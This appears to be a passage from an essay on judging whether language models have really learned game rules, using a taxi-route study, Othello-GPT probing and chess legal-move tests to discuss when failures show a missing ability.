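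The taxi study does well by this standard. Beckmann and colleagues could measure the weak signal separately from the illegal moves it was supposed to explain. They could also produce illegal moves by weakening the signal and adding noise, and reduce them by reversing the change. In the detour test, random edits of the same size removed at most 9% of the probability on illegal moves. The methods that found a good map in one model found poor maps in two others, so they don't find a good map in every model.

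The conclusion also depends on what the remedy supplies. If someone lists the legal moves and the model picks one, the move's legality is almost no evidence that the model knows the rules. The table shows how much the conclusion weakens as the help increases.

| Help | What it adds | What a legal move then shows |
|---|---|---|
| A space after the last move | Nothing about chess | The model could already find a legal move |
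| Three examples and a repeated record | The format, and more computation | The ability was already in the weights |
| The true position | The current state of the game | The model can get from a position to a legal move |
| A list of legal moves | The result of applying the rules | The model can pick from a list |
| Training on many more games | Possibly the ability itself | Little about what the model could do before |

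The defence that an obstacle hid the model's ability can't be falsified if the obstacle is described only as whatever caused the failure. Somebody can always say that a better prompt would have worked, however many prompts have failed. The history of GPT-4o shows that a better prompt sometimes does work, so one or two failures don't establish that an ability is missing. But if remedies that help similar models make no difference, and nothing inside the network suggests a hidden ability, we should conclude that the ability probably isn't there, and revise that conclusion if someone finds a prompt that works.

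Sceptics can protect their view in the same way, by attributing every success to an unidentified pattern. They too need to say which result would count against their view. The edits that changed Othello-GPT's internal board to positions no legal game can reach were a good test of this kind.

The defence is weakest when it blames the failure on an unfamiliar situation. Unfamiliarity may well be part of the cause, as it was for the taxi model late in long routes. But saying that a model has learned the rules of chess implies that it can apply them in positions it has never encountered. If GPT-5 still missed checks in random placements when given a plain list of the pieces, and the unusual arrangement was the only remaining explanation, then it would have learned the rule about check only for familiar positions.
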